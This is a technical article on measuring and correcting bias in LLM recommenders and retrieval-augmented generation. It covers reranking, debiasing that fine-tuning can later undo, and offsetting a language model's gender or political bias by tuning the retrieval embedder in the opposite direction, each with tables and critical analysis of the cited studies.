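FUDLR was tested on BIGRec with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The table gives results for the top five recommended films, where "less popular" means outside the most popular fifth. Reweighting and reranking are the two parts of IFairLRS.

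| Method | Right film in the top five | Share of less popular films | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.20% | 32.6% | 34.8 |
| Reweighting | 1.80% | 45.3% | 41.0 |
| Reranking | 1.02% | 40.8% | 1.1 |
| Both | 0.84% | 50.1% | 41.6 |
| FUDLR | 2.26% | 32.8% | 1.3 |

FUDLR is fast, although its 1.3 hours come on top of the original training, but it hardly changed the recommendations. The share of less popular films rose by 0.2 percentage points, and accuracy improved by three correct recommendations in 5,000. When the researchers optimized it for fairness alone, the share rose to 37.0% but accuracy fell to 1.84%, which is the usual trade-off between the two.

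The results for gender are also unclear. When the prompt stated the user's gender, the gap in accuracy between men and women shrank from 0.33 to 0.01 percentage points for the top five recommendations but grew from 0.07 to 0.50 points for the top twenty. Because so few recommendations were correct, either change could be due to chance.

The method is also limited against inherited bias because it can reverse only the effects of recommendation examples. If Llama learned an association in pre-training, no recommendation example is the source of it. At best, unlearning some of these examples might offset the association.

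### Reranking the output

Reranking leaves the model as it is and changes the order of its results. A simple version fills the list from the top, each time taking the best remaining candidate from whichever group is below its target share. Engineers usually measure the cost with NDCG, which stands for normalised discounted cumulative gain. If the result at rank *i* has relevance *r*ᵢ, then

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible order}}$$

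Suppose a careers search returns three pages with relevance 3, 2 and 1, and only the last is about a woman. The DCG is 3 + 1.26 + 0.50 = 4.76, and since this is the best order, NDCG is 1. Swapping the second and third pages gives 3 + 0.63 + 1 = 4.63, and NDCG falls to 0.97. Swapping the first and third instead reduces it to 0.79. If the second and third pages had been equally relevant, swapping them would not have changed NDCG.

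These calculations assume that the relevance labels are accurate. If the labels, whether from assessors or clicks, were too low for the page about the woman, a swap that improved the list would lower NDCG.

The loss of accuracy in real systems varies widely. Jiang and colleagues found that IFairLRS barely affected accuracy. When Li and colleagues tested its two parts together on BIGRec, accuracy fell by 62% on films and 59% on video games. When Yin and colleagues applied both parts to LC-Rec, accuracy over the top ten recommendations fell by 8% for art supplies and 7% for video games, and rose slightly for musical instruments. Li's and Yin's teams used different recommenders and their own versions of the method, so neither set of results predicts how much accuracy another company would lose.

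Reranking also cannot add candidates that the earlier stage left out. If a dense retriever returns only ten women among its thousand candidates, the reranker can move those ten up, but it cannot add any others.

### Group labels and effects on other groups

Most of these corrections require labels showing who or what belongs to each group. The labels for the BERT rerankers came from lists of 158 words and names for each gender, UP5 needs users' recorded gender or age for training, and a reranker needs a label for every candidate. These labels are often missing, as they were in the audit of LinkedIn's candidate search. Popularity is an exception because every platform can count views, which may be one reason Ghost and IFairLRS could target it directly.

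Reducing one bias can increase another. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four correction methods to ten language models and measured bias about gender, profession, religion and race. Corrections aimed at one of these biases often affected the others. Sivakumar and colleagues found that a debiasing prompt asking a model to reconsider its answers weakened bias transfer for nationality but strengthened it for sexual orientation.

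Training against several biases at once does not work reliably. When Jin and colleagues corrected RoBERTa for group names, dialect and gender together, one combination of methods produced a useless coreference model in five of six runs. UP5 did better with a combined prompt for gender, age and occupation, which brought the average AUC down to 53.2%, but all three attributes came from the same users and the same task.

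### Fine-tuning after a correction

Companies often retrain their rankers, which may undo a correction. *GRADIEND* (2025) combined a method for editing gender bias out of a model's weights with fine-tuning on a set of pronoun puzzles. In GPT-2, fine-tuning after the edit removed the edit's effect. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, kept the benefit whether the edit came before or after fine-tuning. For most of the other models, fine-tuning alone reduced bias, and the edit added little.

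Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *RobustDebias*, report the opposite tendency, that ordinary fine-tuning of BERT models often amplifies social bias. The difference probably comes from the data, since pronoun puzzles give a model reason to look beyond stereotypes and most text does not. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which a model can do while serving a small group badly. Gandhi and colleagues instead adapt distributionally robust optimisation, which in its basic form minimises the loss of whichever group *g* currently fares worst:

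$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

They report much less bias with little loss of performance.

Correcting bias after fine-tuning avoids the risk that fine-tuning will erase the correction, though *GRADIEND* found that this sometimes slightly reduced performance on the task. The correction must also be repeated for every product and every retraining. Netflix retrains GenRec for ranking more often than it adapts the backbone, so in a system like this, a correction to the backbone would need to be retested after each retraining.

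### Testing on a different measure

Researchers often judge a correction by the measure it targets. The BERT rerankers were trained against a detector of gendered words, and their fairness was then scored by counting words from the same lists. Hua and colleagues trained UP5 against a classifier and reported how well a classifier could extract gender. They also tried to extract it with a learned prompt, which failed too. But neither test covered the recommendations.

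Methods for general language models have the same problem. *BiasEdit* (2025) edits a small part of a model's weights and reports its results mainly as a stereotype score, the percentage of cases where the model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a contrary one (ideally 50%). BiasEdit brought the score to between 46% and 57%, while earlier methods mostly left it above 60%. The paper also reported little harm to the models' general abilities. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) confirmed that BiasEdit reduces bias on various datasets, but found that it significantly lowered every model's language modelling score, a measure of whether the model prefers meaningful sentences to meaningless ones. It also found that fine-tuning on text with the groups swapped worked well for some datasets and kinds of bias and poorly for others.

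A corrected ranker therefore needs a test that was not used in its training. The word-swapping test that Abolghasemi and colleagues used is one candidate for the BERT rerankers. A ranker that had only learned to push down all gendered passages could still fail this test by ranking the men's pages above the women's.

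## Offsetting the bias of one component with another

In many AI systems, a language model answers questions using documents that a separate search model finds. If the answers are biased, engineers can give the search model an opposite bias without changing the language model. They don't need to know whether the original bias came from a backbone or from later training, because they only need to correct the combined result.

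### Two backbones and a document collection

This design is known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An embedder, the model inside a dense retriever, finds documents relevant to the question. The system adds those documents to the prompt, and a language model writes the answer. The embedder and the language model usually start from different backbones, so each can inherit its own biases, and the document collection can add more.

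*Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) measures all of these on one scale, adapted from the rank bias measure used for search results. Each question contributes one text, either a retrieved document or a final answer. The score is the share of texts that relate to women (or conservative views) minus the share that relate to men (or liberal views), so it runs from −1 to +1. If every answer names either a man or a woman, a score of −0.62 means that 81% of them name a man.

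*E* is the score of the documents that the embedder ranks first, *L* is the score of the language model's answers without documents, and *R* is the score of the whole system's answers. *E* includes any skew in the document collection.

GPT-4o wrote the questions. The gender set has 317 questions, including 145 for testing, and either a man's or a woman's name can correctly answer each one (for example, "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?"). The political set has 800 questions, including 200 for testing, and each has a liberal and a conservative answer. One is about how gun control affects public safety. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which group each document related to. On a sample of political documents, it agreed with human annotators 60% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another only 64% of the time, so the political scores for embedders are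 rough.

### Training 120 embedders

Kim and colleagues started from GTE-base, an embedder with 109 million parameters, and fine-tuned it with a contrastive loss. The positives were documents about women or with conservative views, and the negatives were documents about men or with liberal views. To protect search quality, they either trained only the last few layers or trained the whole model and then mixed its weights with the original ones:

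$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

They made 60 embedders for each kind of bias by varying λ, the number of layers, the learning rate and the length of training. From each set of 60, they chose 20 that covered the range of bias and connected each one to six language models. Each language model received only the top-ranked document.

The system's bias rose roughly linearly with the embedder's bias in all six models. For a question about who is known for leading a civil rights movement, the original embedder retrieved a text about Martin Luther King Jr., and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters named him. When a retrained embedder retrieved a text about Rosa Parks instead, the same model named her. An embedder could therefore offset the bias of a language model about 3,700 times its size. For the gender questions, this is less surprising than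 it sounds, because the prompt asks for a name and the retrieved text contains one.

The table shows the system's bias *R* with the original embedder, whose own bias *E* was −0.25 for gender and −0.43 for politics, and the value of *E* that would bring *R* to zero. The sensitivity *s* is how much *R* changes when *E* changes by 1. The values of *s* here are estimates, each taken from the slope of the straight line through those two points. For Llama 8B on gender, *s* is 0.62/(0.38 + 0.25) = 0.98.

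| Language model | Gender: *R*, best *E*, slope | Politics: *R*, best *E*, slope |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.62, +0.38, 0.98 | −0.50, +0.40, 0.60 |
| Llama 70B | −0.56, +0.34, 0.95 | −0.50, +0.11, 0.93 |
| Llama 405B | −0.64, +0.32, 1.12 | −0.47, +0.04, 1.00 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.51, +0.35, 0.85 | −0.25, +0.43, 0.29 |
| Gemma 27B | −0.52, +0.38, 0.83 | −0.02, −0.22, 0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.66, +0.38, 1.05 | −0.52, +0.53, 0.54 |

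In 11 of the 12 cases, the best embedder leaned the opposite way from the original system, although the one for Llama 405B on politics was almost neutral. A neutral embedder would often not have been enough to remove the bias. With *E* at zero, Llama 8B would still have a gender bias of about −0.37.

### Testing the linear relation

Kim and colleagues describe the results with the relation

$$R = sE + L + e$$

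where *e* covers everything else about the documents, such as their quality and relevance. It looks like a recipe for predicting a system's bias from its parts, but their own measurements show that it isn't one.

For Llama 8B on gender, *L* is −0.52, *E* is −0.25 and *R* is −0.62. If *e* were zero, *s* would have to be 0.4, but the slope is about 0.98, which makes *e* about +0.15. The politics figures fit much worse. There *L* is −0.85, *E* is −0.43 and *R* is −0.50, so

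$$e = R - L - sE = 0.35 + 0.43\,s$$

Since the slope *s* is not negative, *e* must be at least +0.35, and if *s* is 0.60, *e* is about +0.61. Reading liberal-leaning documents made the liberal-leaning model's answers less liberal. Without *e*, a slope of 0.60 would put its score at −1.11, which is outside the scale.

The relation therefore describes what happens when only the embedder changes. It can't predict *R* for a new combination, because the only way to find *e* is to measure *R*. Kim and colleagues also say that knowing the bias of the embedder and the language model is not enough to tell whether the combination will be more or less biased.

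The prompt may partly explain the large residual. Its instruction was to choose the best answer, with "based on the CONTEXT" added only when a document was provided, so *L* and *R* come from different instructions.

In *ReFaRAG*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues repeated the political test without retraining any embedder. For each question, they retrieved the best liberal document and the best conservative one, then picked one at random with a set probability. Picking the conservative document 75% of the time gives an *E* of +0.5. The relation was again roughly linear in all four models. This is stronger evidence that the documents cause the change, because the embedder's weights stayed the same.

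Their results also show a problem with *L*, which counts a refusal as zero and so understates the bias of a model that often refuses. Without documents, Mistral refused to choose in 73.5% of cases and scored −0.22, but its bias was −0.83 on the questions it did answer. With documents, it answered almost everything and its bias was much weaker, even though its score moved further from zero, to −0.355. Gemma 9B scored −0.145 without documents, which looks nearly neutral, but it answered only 29 of the 200 questions and gave the liberal answer every time.

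### When an offset is possible

Setting *R* to zero gives the embedder bias that a full correction needs:

$$E^{*} = -\frac{L+e}{s}$$

*E* can't go beyond −1 or +1, so a full correction is possible only if *L* + *e*, the system's bias with a neutral embedder, is no larger than *s* in absolute value. If this bias is −0.3 and the sensitivity is 0.6, an embedder bias of +0.5 cancels it. With a sensitivity of 0.2, the embedder would need a bias of +1.5, and even a system that retrieved only conservative documents would still have a bias of −0.1.

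Kim and colleagues found a real case of this in Qwen 2 7B, which had a strong political bias and very low sensitivity. Gemma 27B also had low sensitivity, but its political bias was already close to zero. Strong bias doesn't always come with low sensitivity, since Mistral had an *L* of −0.81 on politics but responded to the documents more than either Gemma model did.

Sensitivity also depends on the subject, as all six models followed the documents closely on gender but mostly less closely on politics. When a retrained embedder found a Republican text on energy policy, Llama 8B switched to the free-market answer, while Gemma 9B still chose government investment. The collection also limits this method, because an embedder can't retrieve conservative documents that the collection doesn't contain.

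### Objections to the offset

An offset tuned to one language model may fail badly with another. The best political embedder for Mistral has a bias of +0.53. If a company kept that embedder but replaced Mistral with Llama 405B, the estimated slope implies that the system would have a bias of 1.00 × (0.53 − 0.04) = +0.49, about as conservative as the uncorrected system was liberal. The risk is much smaller for gender, where the best embedder bias is between +0.32 and +0.38 for all six models.

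Kim and colleagues reply that companies usually keep their components fixed and can choose an embedder for each system. They acknowledge that they offer no way to identify the right embedder in advance. A company would have to test embedders on questions like those its users ask, and repeat the test whenever it changed the language model.

They also tested changes to the collection, using 352 documents for gender and 2,564 for politics, split equally between the two sides. They picked an embedder that brought the system's bias with Llama 405B close to zero on this balanced collection, then varied the balance. Small changes kept the bias close to zero. Larger ones shifted it in proportion, except with a heavily retrained embedder, where the relation was no longer linear. The offset therefore holds when a collection changes gradually, but not when a large, one-sided archive is imported.

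Another objection is that the embedder may choose documents for their slant rather than their relevance. Kim and colleagues measured search quality by NDCG for the top result on seven standard datasets. The original embedder scored 0.526. The best gender embedders scored 0.519 to 0.528, practically no loss, and the best political ones scored 0.481 to 0.526. The largest loss, about 9%, was in the embedder for Llama 8B. But these datasets are separate from the bias questions, so the scores don't show whether the documents retrieved for those questions became less relevant.

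Two alternatives to fine-tuning did worse. Strengthening the part of each question's embedding that pointed towards "female" or "republican" also shifted the system's bias, but it cut NDCG to 0.419 or lower for gender and to between 0.369 and 0.506 for politics. Choosing at random among the top three or eight documents hardly changed anything, because most of those documents were biased in the same direction.

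The score is also limited because it compares only two groups and, as with rank bias, opposite skews can cancel out. Kim and colleagues corrected gender and politics separately, and an embedder tuned for one might shift the other. If the company also uses the deliberately biased embedder for an ordinary search page, there is no language model bias to offset, so users see the skewed ranking directly.

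### Using more than one document

Most RAG systems give the language model several documents. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the relation to two, three and five:

$$R = \sum_{p=1}^{k} w_p E_p + c$$

Here *E*ₚ is the bias of the documents at position *p*, *w*ₚ is the language model's sensitivity to that position, and *c* is the system's bias when the documents are neutral. They estimated *c* from the complete system, so they did not have to predict it from *L*.

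The researchers varied the documents' slant at each position and tested the fitted relation on held-out combinations. The relation explained 90–99% of the variation in political bias. For gender bias, it explained about 99% with two documents but only 40% for Gemma 9B with five, perhaps because Gemma refused so many questions. Llama relied most on the first document, while Qwen relied on the documents more evenly for politics and more on later ones for gender. An offset therefore has to account for the documents' order as well as their overall balance.

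The gender test also shows how strongly a collection can affect a nearly neutral model. It asked the models to choose between a man and a woman who both fitted the question, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for an influential philosopher. The collection, made up of Wikipedia biographies of historical figures, had a bias of −0.49, and the embedder's top documents had a bias of −0.80. Llama 8B's bias was −0.07 without documents, −0.80 with the top document and −0.66 with five documents.

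Zhao and colleagues then used the fitted weights to choose documents. Their method, FARO, gives each document a penalty or bonus that depends on its slant and position. It tries 81 strengths of this adjustment and keeps the most relevant selection with a predicted bias between −0.1 and +0.1. When they ran the systems, the actual bias fell within that range in 17 of 24 combinations of model, subject and number of documents. For Llama with two documents, political bias went from −0.26 to −0.04 and gender bias from −0.80 to +0.02. Gemma's political bias hardly changed.

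They also measured the loss of relevance on the bias questions themselves, on a scale from 0 for the least relevant of 20 candidates to 1 for the most relevant. On politics, Llama scored at least 0.98, but Qwen scored between 0.81 and 0.88. On gender, the scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.99, partly because the collection had fewer suitable documents about women. The relevance scores came from the embedder, so if it underrated documents about women, the true loss was smaller.

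### When retrieval reduces bias without an offset

Earlier studies found that biases in retrieved text often carry over into the answers. In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, Parihar and Cheng (2026) criticize some of those studies for using documents of only one or two sentences. They gave Llama 3 8B five passages of about 250 words from ordinary collections, not selected for any slant, and measured stereotypes about ten attributes, including race, religion and disability. The table gives the overall score, where higher means more biased.

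| | No documents | Wikipedia articles | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 2.77 | 3.41 | 3.53 |

With direct answers, the documents reduced bias for nine of the ten attributes, all except socio-economic status. Parihar and Cheng suggest that varied text disrupts the model's stereotypes. The political results for Llama 8B fit this idea, since even documents that leaned liberal made its answers less liberal. Neither experiment included irrelevant text as a control, so the longer prompt alone might explain the improvement.

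The higher scores in the second row come mainly from combining step-by-step reasoning with documents, although Parihar and Cheng attribute them to the reasoning. Reasoning without documents raised the score by only 0.05, while adding documents to a model that reasoned raised it by 0.64 or more. This is an interaction like the one in the two-by-two example of backbones and training data. Parihar and Cheng ran each experiment once, so the exact size of the interaction is uncertain.

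In the offset experiments, the language model gave a single name or chose between two answers, without reasoning first. A company that tunes an embedder on direct answers and later turns on step-by-step reasoning would therefore have to measure the system's bias again, even if it kept the same language model and documents.
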